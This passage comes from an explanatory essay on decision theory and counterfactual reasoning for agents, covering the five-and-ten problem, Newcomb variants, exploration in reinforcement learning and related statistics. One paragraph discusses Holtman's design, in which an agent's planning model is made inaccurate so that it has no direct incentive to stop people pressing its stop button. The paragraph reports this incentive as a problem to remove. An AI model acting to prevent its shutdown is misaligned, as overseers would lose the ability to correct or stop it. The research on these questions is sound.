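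The assumption matters when there is a twin and a consistency checker. The twin runs the same code, so it takes c, and the checker pays nothing if a and c differ. The hundred records are the same as before because a and c never differ in them. Suppose someone intercepts the program's output and changes "5" to "10". The payoff is $10 with plain bills but $0 with the twin. The analyst has the same data and the same fitted line in both cases, but the line gives the right payoff for this intervention only with plain bills.

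The program might still do well by using the line. It and its twin would both take the $10, and each would get $10. The line correctly predicts the effect of changing the code that both run, even though it mispredicts the effect of changing the output alone.

In the game between two identical programs that can cooperate or defect, these two questions lead to different choices. Suppose in half the records both programs cooperated and got 2 each, and in the other half both defected and got 1 each. A learner without the column for c concludes that cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. A learner that knows the rules of the game and holds c fixed will defect, as a causal reasoner would. The analyst can therefore settle this old dispute in decision theory by deleting a column, perhaps without realizing it.

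The payoff could depend on c even without a twin. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that can overheat, and some of its actions require more computation than others. A model that treats the action as a single simple input may leave out what it took to compute that action.

Demski made a related point in reply to Ian Televan, a reader of the post by abramdemski and Garrabrant. He said that an agent that thinks only about its environment and ignores its own source code has already "solved" the five-and-ten problem, because it has drawn a boundary between itself and the world. Televan had described doing something similar when making decisions, by being "selectively blind" to facts that would make an option impossible. Demski saw the remaining problem as specifying exactly how to be blind in a way that reliably gives good results. Deleting c is one way to do this, and it works for the bills,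 but the twin shows that it needs a justification from outside the data.

### The same assumption in statistics

Statisticians draw the same distinction when a doctor's choice of treatment might carry information about the patient. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) uses one variable for the treatment selected for a person and another for the treatment they get. The two always match in the data, but it still makes sense to ask what would happen to someone who was selected for aspirin and prevented from taking it.

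The usual analysis assumes "ignorability", which means that once we know which treatment someone got, knowing which one they were selected for doesn't help us predict the outcome any further. This assumption would fail if people tended to take aspirin for evening headaches, and evening headaches lasted longer. We can't test it with the data, because we would need people who took the aspirin without having been selected for it. The paper concludes that any justification must be non-empirical. The most convincing one is that the selection was made by a randomising device unconnected with anything that could affect the outcomes. This is very close to the promise that Garrabrant found in the private random bits.

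*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) describes graphs that split a treatment into two nodes. One node is the value the treatment would naturally take (c in the bills example), and the other is the value someone sets (a).

An example from Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, shows what can happen when analysts leave out the reason for a choice. Physicians at a clinic give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. Age also affects recovery. With one possible setting of the model, the results are:

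| | Older patients' treatment | Other patients' treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among those who got it | 0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery if everyone got it | 40% | 30% |

Each age group gets only one treatment, so there is no overlap if the model includes age. Leaving age out creates overlap, but the comparison then favours the wrong treatment. Like c in the bills example, age determines the choice and also affects the outcome. But the clinic could randomly assign treatments within each age group, whereas a program that always takes the bill it computes never produces an entry in which a and c differ.

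Emadi also has a family of models that fits this situation. In each model, one variable is random and the others copy it, directly or through one another, so the records show only that all the variables always agree. Three variables, such as the bill computed, the bill taken and the amount paid, can be arranged in nine ways. The payment might copy the bill taken or the bill computed, for example. All nine arrangements produce the same records, but changing the bill taken by hand affects the payment only in some of them.

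In a related construction with seven variables, Emadi proves that no method can recover a randomly chosen arrangement from observations alone with probability greater than 1/512, however large the sample. Positivity matters here, unlike in the XOR models. Emadi shows that if every combination of values has a positive probability, the sources of randomness are independent, and the graph of causes is known, then the effects of interventions are almost fully determined. This supports part of the case for treating the two problems as one, since missing overlap is what leaves the answer undetermined, but the graph of causes still has to come from another source.

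### Writing the assumptions down

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that all induction needs assumptions. Any record of past sunrises fits some curve on which the sun doesn't rise tomorrow, yet nobody concludes that astronomers have hidden their predictions in their choice of curve. If the complaint about the line counts against extrapolating to the $10, it counts equally against all extrapolation.

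This is a good reply to the cubic, because even the cubic's advocates would give it up once someone had taken a $10 bill. It is less convincing as a reply about c, as an argument in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) helps to show. The paper considers an agent that records each state of its environment, its action and the next state, and learns to predict the next state from the other two. A predictor can fit the whole record without using the action. It could be a lookup table that lists which state followed which. Or it could simulate the agent's own processor and use the simulated output in place of the action, which means using c where it should use a.

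Holtman answers that the record isn't enough, so learning systems also need a preference for compact rules. If the record is large, especially if it includes random exploration, this preference will usually produce a predictor that uses the action properly.

For the bills, however, "the payoff is a" and "the payoff is c" are equally short rules once both columns are available. If the learner has to work out c by simulating the program, the rule that uses a is shorter, and the learner will probably choose it. Choosing the shorter rule is a convenient default, but a rule's length isn't evidence about whether there is a twin in the next room.

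Holtman's main proposal is that designers write down the counterfactual model. They draw one diagram of the "learning world", where the agent acts and collects its records, and another of the "planning world". The agent finds the best action in the planning world, then takes it in the real one. Designers can make the planning world inaccurate on purpose. In one design, the real agent has a stop button, but in its planning world the button doesn't stop it. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to keep people from pressing the button.

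A planning world for the two bills would contain a decision with two options and an arrow from the decision to the payoff. It would leave out the code that determines the choice, so neither option would be impossible there, and the agent would take the $10. Holtman notes that an agent could learn a model of its own behaviour from its records, but none of the designs uses such a model for planning. Some self-knowledge may still get in, because an agent that has to infer the state of its environment from limited sensors may also infer details of its own hardware.

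This proposal answers the charge of hiding the counterfactual, because anyone can inspect the diagram and object to it. It also fits Demski and Garrabrant's remark that carving the world into an agent and everything else is "most of the work". Holtman gives that work to the designer, who in the twin's case has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the agent's decision to the twin's bill. Taking the $10 pays $10 if the arrow is there, but nothing if it is left out and the twin's bill is fixed at $5.

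## The view that no impossible world need be considered

Holtman avoids the impossible action by leaving the program's code out of the planning world. The researcher Jessica Taylor has looked for ways to keep the code in without supposing that the program outputs something it doesn't.

Taylor starts with a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes the $5. Later it runs A on the same input and sees the output "5". The robot remembers thinking that it could have taken the $10. If it was right, there is a possible world in which it took the $10 and A outputs "10". But anyone can compute that A outputs "5", so that world contains a contradiction. The supposition that A outputs "10" is a logical counterfactual, one kind of counterpossible. Taylor rejects such suppositions because nobody has a good account of them, and because reasoning about them has to stop before it reaches the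 contradiction. She accepts that the robot's sense of having had a choice still needs explaining, and offers two explanations.

### No fact about the other bill

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what an untaken action would have brought. There are only the agent's actions and observations. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know which bill it will take, so both are possible as far as it knows. It can work out that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $10, and then choose the better guaranteed payoff. These "if … then" statements are those of standard logic, and they are informative only while the agent is uncertain. Once it knows that it takes the $5, any statement that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true, whatever follows the "then".

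Taylor later modelled this in linear logic, where using a premise consumes it. A vending machine works like this, because the dollar is gone once you have the candy bar. The agent has one premise, Start, and two rules:

Start → End and $5

Start → End and $10

The agent can build a plan from either rule but not both, because using one consumes Start. To account for the agent's code, Taylor adds that taking a bill gives the agent a token, which proves that its code outputs that bill. The agent gets the token only by acting, so it can't use the code to predict its choice.

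Taylor notes that this wouldn't work if the code had to answer after a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run those steps and then do the opposite. Most real programs have deadlines. A program can't fully simulate itself before its deadline, but it might find a shorter proof of what it will do, as the five-and-ten program does.

An agent that is certain of its choice too early can also prove that taking the other bill brings nothing. Taylor's remedy is to have the agent seek the highest payoff it can guarantee. If this agent knew that its code outputs "5", it could prove that taking the $10 brings a million dollars, and would then take the $10. So it can't correctly know that it will take the $5. Taylor acknowledges that this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution.

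Her main worry about nonrealism was that a choice can be open from one point of view and settled from another. Suppose an auditor with a faster computer works out that the program will take the $5. From the auditor's position, every statement about what would have happened if the program had taken the $10 is true, so the auditor can't use that comparison to call the choice a mistake.

A related idea, the "epistemic criterion", lets an agent suppose anything it doesn't yet know to be false. Someone who hasn't factorised 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and draw conclusions, then withdraw them on finding that it equals 49 × 79. The criterion doesn't restrict what the agent may conclude from a supposition. The five-and-ten program doesn't know its output while it searches, so it may suppose that it takes the $10, but it still concludes from the spurious proof that doing so brings nothing.

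### What happens to potential outcomes

In Holland's framework, each decision has two potential outcomes, Y(5) and Y(10), whichever bill the agent takes. Taken literally, nonrealism denies this. If the agent took the $5, Y(10) never had a value, so no value is missing from the record.

Some statisticians have similar doubts. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), following Philip Dawid, calls potential outcomes "entirely unnecessary" for causal inference. It argues that they could be real only in a universe whose present state and physical laws determine its whole future. Even there, it would be hard to fit in an outside agent who freely decides whether to give a treatment.

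Taylor's objection differs from Dawid's, which concerns a lack of determinism in the outcome. The two-bill world has the determinism that potential outcomes are said to need, because the payoff follows with certainty from the bill taken. Taylor doubts whether an agent with this code could have taken the other bill, because the choice is deterministic.

Dawid also distinguishes hypotheticals from counterfactuals. "If I take the $10, what will I get?" is a hypothetical, because the speaker hasn't chosen yet. "I took the $5, but what would the $10 have brought?" is a counterfactual. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he describes his approach as "hypothetical forecasting" and says he is annoyed that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals altogether. A nonrealist of Taylor's kind can accept the same distinction. The analyst with the all-$5 log mainly wants to know what a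 policy of taking the $10 would bring, and a nonrealist can treat that question as a forecast about future decisions.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes is metaphysical, because no experiment can show both outcomes for the same unit, but it defends the separate distribution of each. With the two envelopes, for example, trials can show that each pays $7.50 on average, but not what the unopened envelope would have paid on a particular occasion.

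*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls our inability to see both outcomes a logical limitation and not merely a statistical one. This limitation differs from the program's difficulty, though the two are easy to confuse. A person could have taken either bill alone, even though one decision can't show both results, whereas one of the program's two actions could not have occurred.

Statisticians and philosophers haven't settled the dispute. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), it is about the extra variables that Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory of causal graphs, uses to make his models deterministic. Dawid denies that we have grounds to believe these variables exist. The paper gives counterfactuals a meaning even when no realistic deterministic model exists, so one can reject Pearl's assumptions without giving up counterfactuals.

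A nonrealist can also treat the undefined value of the $10 as correct. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes "austerity", which means leaving whatever an agent considers impossible out of its model. The statistician Leonard Savage's classic framework violates austerity because it treats an act as assigning a consequence to every state of the world, and the agent has to rank every possible assignment, even "nuclear war if it rains, and an alien attack if it doesn't". The post favors the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent gives probabilities and values to propositions, including propositions about its own actions, and omits any with probability zero. A program certain that it will take the $5 then has no value for the $10 and doesn't need one.

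This is consistent, but the program must have compared the bills before it became certain. One of the post's authors thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control. On the nonrealist view, the program's uncertainty about its choice keeps the probability of taking the $10 above zero, as positivity does for the analyst. But the program can lose that uncertainty by thinking, while an analyst who lacks positivity can get it by collecting data.

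### A different program at the same table

Taylor's second explanation is policy-dependent source code. A program can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken the $10 after being shown its code, the code it was shown would have been B instead of A. The contradiction arises only because the robot mistakenly kept the code fixed while changing the action.

The drawback is an unusual view of time. We normally assume that what an agent sees depends only on what it has already done, but here the code that the robot sees in the morning depends on which bill it takes in the afternoon. Earlier events must differ too, since the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects such a chain to end in different random events, initial conditions or physical laws, or in the agent being somewhere else in the world.

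On this view, we compare programs instead of considering an impossible action. Suppose there are 100 tables, half with programs that take the $5 and half with programs that take the $10. To find out what taking the $10 would have brought at one of the $5 tables, we look at the $10 tables, just as a statistician uses treated patients to estimate what treatment would have done for untreated ones.

This works only if the unit is the table. A table could have had a different program, so it meets Holland's requirement that a unit be "potentially exposable" to each cause. A program doesn't meet that requirement, because it could not have been a different program, just as a pupil, on Holland's view, could not have been exposed to a different race. Making the table the unit changes the question from which bill this program should take to which program should be at the table. A programmer can reasonably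 ask that and collect data on it, but the program still has to decide which bill to take.

The comparison also raises a familiar statistical problem. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* explains that potential outcomes are well-defined only if each treatment has one version. "A program that takes the $10" has endless versions, and Taylor concedes that her account doesn't determine which one to consider. The choice doesn't matter if the payoff is just the bill taken, but if it depends on how long the program runs or who wrote it, different versions give different answers.

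The other problem is confounding. Suppose a careless workshop builds all the $10-taking programs, and 60 percent of the $10 bills on its tables are worthless. Those programs get $4 on average, while the programs that take the $5 get $5. Comparing these averages favours taking the $5, even at a table where both bills are genuine.

### Worlds with exceptional agents

Demski's objection to Taylor describes a more elaborate case of confounding. Suppose an agent faces the two bills repeatedly and has learned to take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it has to imagine having a program that takes the $5 despite this experience. The most plausible world containing such a program may be very different from the agent's own. Perhaps repeated choices of this kind are rare there, and the bill marked $5 is worth $100. The agent would then take the $5 because of a payoff that doesn't exist in its own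 world.

Demski imagines a series of programs with exceptions. The Nth program takes the $5 instead of the $10 if at least N rounds have passed and it has taken the $5 in at most one round out of N. Suppose these programs live in worlds with widely varying rewards, and 10 percent of the worlds are far better than ours. By about the tenth program, the agent should find an exception paired with one of these better worlds. If the worlds vary independently, the chance of at least one among the first ten is about 65 percent. Whenever the agent has taken the $10 more than 90 percent of the time, that exception applies and taking the $5 looks good again. Over a hundred rounds, the agent would take the $5 about ten times and lose about $50, and it would never learn to stop. Demski admits to playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason, and the conclusion depends on invented figures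 for how worlds and programs are paired.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger. If an agent built to maximise its money takes the $5, there are three possible explanations: taking the $5 does maximise its money, it wants something else, or it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual keeps the code and the goal fixed, which requires the first explanation. Taylor finds that one the hardest to imagine, because we can easily picture an agent with another goal or a faulty design.

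She conceded that the other two kinds of world might still be odd in ways that cause trouble, because each strange choice is evidence that an unusual process built the agent. She compared this to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smoking is evidence of cancer but does not cause it. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail. Taylor later said that it worked less well than she had thought. Her work on linear logic moved her back towards nonrealism, though not confidently.

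One way to avoid the exceptional worlds is to change as little as possible. We can imagine a program exactly like A, except that it returns "10" in this one decision. Let U take a program as its input and pay for the bill that program returns. The agent then looks for proofs of two statements:

U(A, edited to return "5" here) = 5

U(A, edited to return "10" here) = 10

Both proofs are short, and the Löb argument does not apply, because the second edited program really does return "10". This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it sets the action from outside, as causal decision theory does. If the agent has a twin, someone still has to decide whether to edit one copy or both.

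### Counterfactuals as basic beliefs

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, starts from the permissive theory, on which counterfactuals are beliefs in their own right and need only agree with what happens when the agent acts. With C(A|B) for "if B were so, A would be so", the rule is

C(A|B) and B → A

An agent that takes the $5 may therefore believe anything about the $10.

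Demski argues for a stronger rule using a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to taking the $10. Conditional on taking it, the agent expects to get $10, but it believes counterfactually that it would get only $4.

1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a bet for $1. If the agent takes the $10, the bet pays whatever the agent gets for the bill, minus $4. Otherwise it pays nothing. The agent expects 0.2 × ($10 − $4) = $1.20 from the bet, so it buys.
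2. During the choice, the bookmaker offers 50 cents to buy the bet back. The agent now uses its counterfactual beliefs. If it took the $5, the bet would pay nothing. If it took the $10, the bet would pay $4 − $4 = $0. It sells in either case.
3. Whichever bill it takes, the agent has lost 50 cents on the bets.

The agent gets no new information between the two offers, and the bookmaker needs to know only the agent's beliefs. Demski concludes that a counterfactual expectation should equal the corresponding conditional one. The argument assumes that buying the bet doesn't change which bill the agent takes. It also assumes that the agent uses its conditional expectations to bet beforehand and switches to counterfactual ones when it acts, which is how causal decision theorists usually describe a rational agent.

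One critic asked where the 0.2 comes from. If a random device sometimes forces the agent to take the $10, the agent can sell the bet only when its own choice goes through. In the forced cases it keeps the bet and collects $6, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Demski replied that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to any agent, and that causal decision theory would still advise this one to accept a loss.

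In the earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski was unsure how much weight such arguments deserve. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), published in a philosophy journal, makes a related argument. It describes a single choice in which a causal decision theorist loses money in expectation, then extends it to a Dutch book over two choices.

Demski's argument fails for an action with probability zero. The bet on the $10 would be worth 0 × $6 = $0 in advance, so the agent would pay nothing for it. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to actions an agent knows it won't take. At a probability of 0.001, the bet is worth only 0.6 cents, so the bookmaker can win very little even from a large disagreement. Demski needs positivity in the agent's own beliefs to tie counterfactual beliefs to conditional ones, just as the analyst needs positivity in the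 log.

### Equal, but computed separately

If the two expectations should be equal, the agent could compute the conditional one and use that. Demski's reason for not doing so comes from Troll Bridge, but it also applies to the two bills.

If the agent finds a proof that taking the $10 yields $0, it must lower its conditional expectation for that action to $0, even if it still gives some probability to taking it. An agent that decides by conditional expectations then takes the $5, which makes the proved statement true, so the Löb argument still works.

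Now suppose that the agent keeps a separate counterfactual expectation of $10, which the proof doesn't change. Even if it has the proof, it takes the $10 and gets $10, so the statement is false. The step from "the statement is provable" to "the statement is true" no longer works, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove the statement. Without a proof, the conditional expectation can stay at $10 too. The two expectations are then equal, and would differ only if the agent had a proof, which never happens.

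This also explains why Demski disagrees with Taylor. Demski thinks Taylor's nonrealism combines two ideas: that there are no objective facts about untaken actions, and that an agent should evaluate an action by adding that action to what it knows and seeing what follows. Demski accepts something close to the first idea, but thinks the second makes the spurious proof possible again.

The difficulty is making the two expectations agree without deriving one from the other. Demski considers, as one option, a market in conditional bets, which refund the stake if the agent doesn't take the action. As in Benson-Tilsen's market, experience would correct the price of the $10 only when the agent takes it, so Demski expects this version to need the chicken rule. The bets would also have to be unaffected by proofs like the spurious one.

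The subjective theory comes closest to treating the two problems as one. The analyst can't work out from the all-$5 log whether to expect $10 or $0 from the other bill, and a program that is certain to take the $5 can't work it out from coherence. Both can hold a sensible belief about the $10, but it has to come from what they already believe about money.

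## Whether trying the action would answer the question

If the program with the two bills only lacks data on the $10, making it take the $10 occasionally should be enough. The usual method is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent ignores its own calculation with a small probability ε and picks an action at random. If ε is 0.02 and the random pick is equally likely to be either bill, the program has a more than 99 percent chance of trying the $10 within 500 rounds, and one trial shows that taking it pays $10.

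Exploration works for plain bills, then, but partly because it changes the program. A program that sometimes picks at random doesn't provably output "5", so taking the $10 is no longer impossible for it. We can still learn from its trial what the old program would have got by taking the $10, because a plain bill is worth the same whoever takes it and for whatever reason. If the payoff depends on who takes the bill or why, a trial may not answer the agent's question.

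### Two reasons to explore

The bandit agent with the suspect stack tried a $10 bill because the result could raise its income in later rounds. An agent that faces a decision only once has no such reason. It might still explore for the reason Gurkenglas gave, which is to keep the ratio formula from dividing by zero. If the program knows the rules of its world and takes the $10 with probability 0.01, then

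E[U | A = 10] = (0.01 × $10) / 0.01 = $10

The figure comes from the rules, so the program can calculate it before acting, without gathering any data.

It is odd that an agent should have to act at random occasionally to decide well, since someone choosing between two bills is already unsure what she will do until she has finished thinking. Forced exploration can also be disastrous, so in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth more than what they lose by experimenting. That is sensible when an agent will face many similar decisions, but it gives the agent no reason to explore in a decision it will never face again.

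### Exploring without knowing it

According to Demski and Garrabrant, epsilon-exploration works only if the agent can't predict whether it is about to explore. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever the program will pick at random, and the program otherwise takes the $5. After a thousand rounds, the log has about 980 entries with the lamp off, all for the $5, and about 20 with the lamp on, split between the $5 and the $10. If the program treats the lamp as part of its situation, it has no data on taking the $10 with the lamp off. It can also prove that it takes the $5 whenever the lamp is off, so the spurious proof works again in those rounds.

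The program could ignore the lamp and pool all the entries. This would be right for plain bills, but it is the same kind of decision as deleting the column for the computed choice, and the log can't justify it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest hiding the exploration instead, by having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Exploration is harder to hide from the agent when the signal that reveals it also carries useful information. Suppose the $10 bill is counterfeit in a fifth of the rounds. Before each round, the agent sees a code number that depends on whether the bill is genuine and whether the agent is about to explore. The agent also has an accurate probability distribution over everything in the game, including its own behaviour. It reports the value it expects from each bill. In most rounds it gets the bill with the higher reported value, and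 in a few it gets one at random.

An agent that ignores the code can use the ratio formula, since it might take either bill. It values the $5 at $5 and the $10 at 0.8 × $10 = $8, so it takes the $10 and averages $8 in ordinary rounds. By using the code, it could take the $10 only when the bill is genuine, and average

0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $5 = $9

But an agent that updates on the code also learns that it isn't exploring. Taking one of the bills then has probability zero, so the agent no longer has the value it needs for the comparison.

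The agent could get that value from exploring rounds with the same kind of $10 bill, if it knew which code numbers stood for the same kind. It may not be able to learn this from the payoffs alone, because in an ordinary round where it takes the $5, it gets $5 whether the $10 bill is genuine or counterfeit.

Further computation alone can also reveal an exploration step. A logical inductor's later prices may predict a pseudo-random step almost with certainty, even though its early prices did not. By contrast, learning which entries were random would help the analyst with the all-$5 log.

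### Trying an action and adopting it

A drawback of unpredictable exploration is that it shows only what happens when the agent takes the action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even with no risk of getting caught. An exploratory theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing an anomaly, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually.

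Suppose the job pays $100 a week, a theft brings in another $50, and the interviewer rejects anyone whose code steals more than 5 percent of the time. An agent that steals in a random 1 percent of weeks earns $150 in those weeks and $100 in the others. Its records are accurate, and it can collect as many of them as it likes. But if it concludes from them that it should steal every week, the interviewer rejects it and it earns nothing. A statistician would say that there are two versions of theft here, stealing occasionally and stealing every week, and that the log contains only the first.

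Self-driving cars may face the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine a car that chooses a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The trial favours careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off, which makes journeys much longer than in the trial and removes some of the safety benefit. Human drivers have already bullied timid self-driving cars.

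A trial could still answer the question if it tested the whole policy. The manufacturer could put careful cars on the roads of one town for a year and let the other drivers get used to them. Whether exploration helps therefore depends on what the agent varies.

### How accurate estimates lead to the $5

Bell and colleagues study what happens when a learner varies single actions in a world that responds to its policy, meaning the probabilities from which it draws its actions. In standard reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In their Newcomblike decision process, both may also depend directly on the policy.

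Their version of Newcomb's problem has payoffs of $5 and $10 (they give only the numbers). The agent takes either the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The open box holds $5. The predictor can read the agent's probability p of one-boxing, but not the result of the random draw, and puts $10 in the closed box with probability p. So one-boxing is worth 10p on average and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

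p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This payoff function is the same as the one for the two plain bills, with one-boxing in place of taking the $10. The best policy, always one-boxing, earns $10, and the worst, always two-boxing, earns $5. Yet for any fixed p, two-boxing is worth $5 more than one-boxing.

The learners are value-based, meaning they learn a Q function and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The main theorem uses an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Suppose a learner explores less and less, so that in the long run it almost always takes an action with nearly the highest estimate. Suppose also that if its policy settles, its estimates become correct for that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner can then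 settle only on a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting.

In the paper's Newcomb game, only the policy of always two-boxing qualifies. When a learner has nearly settled on one-boxing, the closed box is almost always full. One-boxing then earns about $10, but an occasional exploratory two-boxing earns about $15, so the learner switches. Once it mostly two-boxes, the closed box is almost always empty. Two-boxing then earns about $5 and an exploratory one-boxing earns about $0, so the learner keeps two-boxing. Each estimate is correct for the policy the learner is following at the time, but acting on these estimates lowers its earnings from about $10 to about $5.

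Here exploration itself drives the learner away from the better policy. If the learner doesn't have to explore every action forever, it only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, including always one-boxing, so a learner that began by one-boxing and never tried anything else could keep collecting $10. In the bandit problem, by contrast, never trying anything else left the agent stuck with $5.

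The theorem allows learners to succeed in some cases where something predicts them. If the predictor foresees each action, including exploratory ones, with some fixed accuracy, the expected reward depends only on the action, as in an ordinary learning problem. With a perfect predictor, every trial of one-boxing would bring $10 and every trial of two-boxing $5, so the learner would choose correctly.

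Another example from the same paper is very close to Garrabrant's twin with the consistency checker. Two players draw their actions from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Multiplying these payoffs by five gives the twins' payoffs in dollars. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always taking the $10, always taking the $5, and taking the $10 a third of the time. If the twins have settled on the $5 but each still takes the $10 in 1 percent of rounds, an exploratory $10 almost always meets a $5 and earns nothing, so its average payoff is 10 cents.

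The trials thus lead the learner close to the five-and-ten program's conclusion that taking the $10 brings $0. The learner's conclusion is correct for one twin departing from a shared policy in one round, but it doesn't show what both twins would get if the policy changed.

### When learning never settles

Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes to the same city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes its highest-valued action except when it explores, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle on any policy.

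Bell and colleagues also tested softmax learners, which favour higher-valued actions more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. In a version of the Damascus problem where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and this policy is also ratifiable. Over at least 20,000 simulated runs per cooling rate, the softmax learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. They didn't appear to settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss costs 10, and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. In that game, epsilon-greedy learners switched between moves in longer and longer cycles, but Bell and colleagues haven't proved that the cycles continue forever.

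Research on "performative" reinforcement learning, where putting a policy into use changes the environment, has reached a similar point. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal in the environment it produces. A stable policy isn't necessarily the best one available. In the Newcomb game, for example, a designer who starts with a one-boxing agent finds the closed box full and retrains the agent to take both. The box is then empty, and further retraining changes nothing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes existing methods as aimed at stable but suboptimal policies, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the best one. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there may be no deterministic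 stable policy unless there is a limit on how sensitive the environment is to the policy.

The obvious remedy is to assign values to policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier work, learners of this kind usually ended up with the best of the policies they considered. Bell and colleagues also mention methods that learn to predict a policy's value from the policy itself. These methods would avoid the problem in principle, but the researchers leave open how practical they are.

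*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares policies directly. In a test on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one, the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the optimal policy. But in this test "there is nothing to be learned". The agent got the right answer because its designers had told it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the payoff depends on the policy.

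### A belief that no payoff refutes

In another of Demski's examples with the same $1 and $10 boxes, the agent tries one-boxing, gets $10, and may still not learn that one-boxing is better. The agent plays repeatedly against a perfect predictor and considers two hypotheses about how much each choice would pay. Under the causal hypothesis, the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so two-boxing always pays $1 more. Under the logical hypothesis, the prediction matches the choice, so one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1.

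| After the agent has | Causal: one-boxing | Causal: two-boxing | Logical: one-boxing | Logical: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxed | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| two-boxed | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |

In each row, the hypotheses agree about the action the agent took and disagree about the other one.

Before the choice, the two hypotheses can look very different. If the agent is equally likely to do either action, the causal hypothesis values one-boxing at 0.5 × $10 = $5 and two-boxing at $6. Now suppose the agent one-boxes and gets $10. The logical hypothesis predicted exactly this amount, but the result also fits the causal hypothesis, under which the agent has learned that the box was full. The causal hypothesis now values one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $11.

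Demski sets this in a market of traders like the one Benson-Tilsen used. If the causal hypothesis dominates the market, the price of two-boxing in that round moves to about $11, and traders who bet that it would bring $1 probably lose their money for good. Later observations can't help them, because if the agent two-boxes in the next round and gets $1, the causal explanation is that the box was empty this time.

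The agent may have no reason to experiment. As long as the market can foresee that the agent will two-box, both hypotheses predict the same $1, so the agent expects to learn nothing from the round.

Demski considers this a failure of learning, because an agent should be able to learn the right answer to the five-and-ten problem by experimenting. He leaves open whether traders who believe the logical hypothesis could find a profitable strategy. In his market of conditional bets, these traders would get back the money they bet on two-boxing, while the causal traders would lose money because they valued one-boxing at $5. That market would still need protection from spurious proofs.

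A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent has learned nothing false. The box was full, and the agent would have had $11 if someone had made it take both boxes at the last moment. The logical hypothesis is about a different change, which the predictor would have foreseen. Repeated play can show that agents who one-box get $10 and agents who two-box get $1, and both sides accept this. They disagree about which comparison should guide the choice, and the payoffs give no evidence about that.

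Sam Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's beliefs differently, arguing that they would be reasonable if the agent thought the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment. The agent could never test this belief, because any trial would itself be an experiment. The applicant for the security job was in a similar position, except that its experiments made the action look better than it was.

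### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also found a case in which an agent can have plenty of good experience with an action and then give it up because of a proof. The post *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when a troll blows it up is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for a learning agent, the troll does this if the agent crosses to explore, or if Peano arithmetic, the agent's logic, is inconsistent.

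The agent explores with a small probability. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, taking any action to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. It is certain of whatever it has proved. It can reason about a given round as follows:

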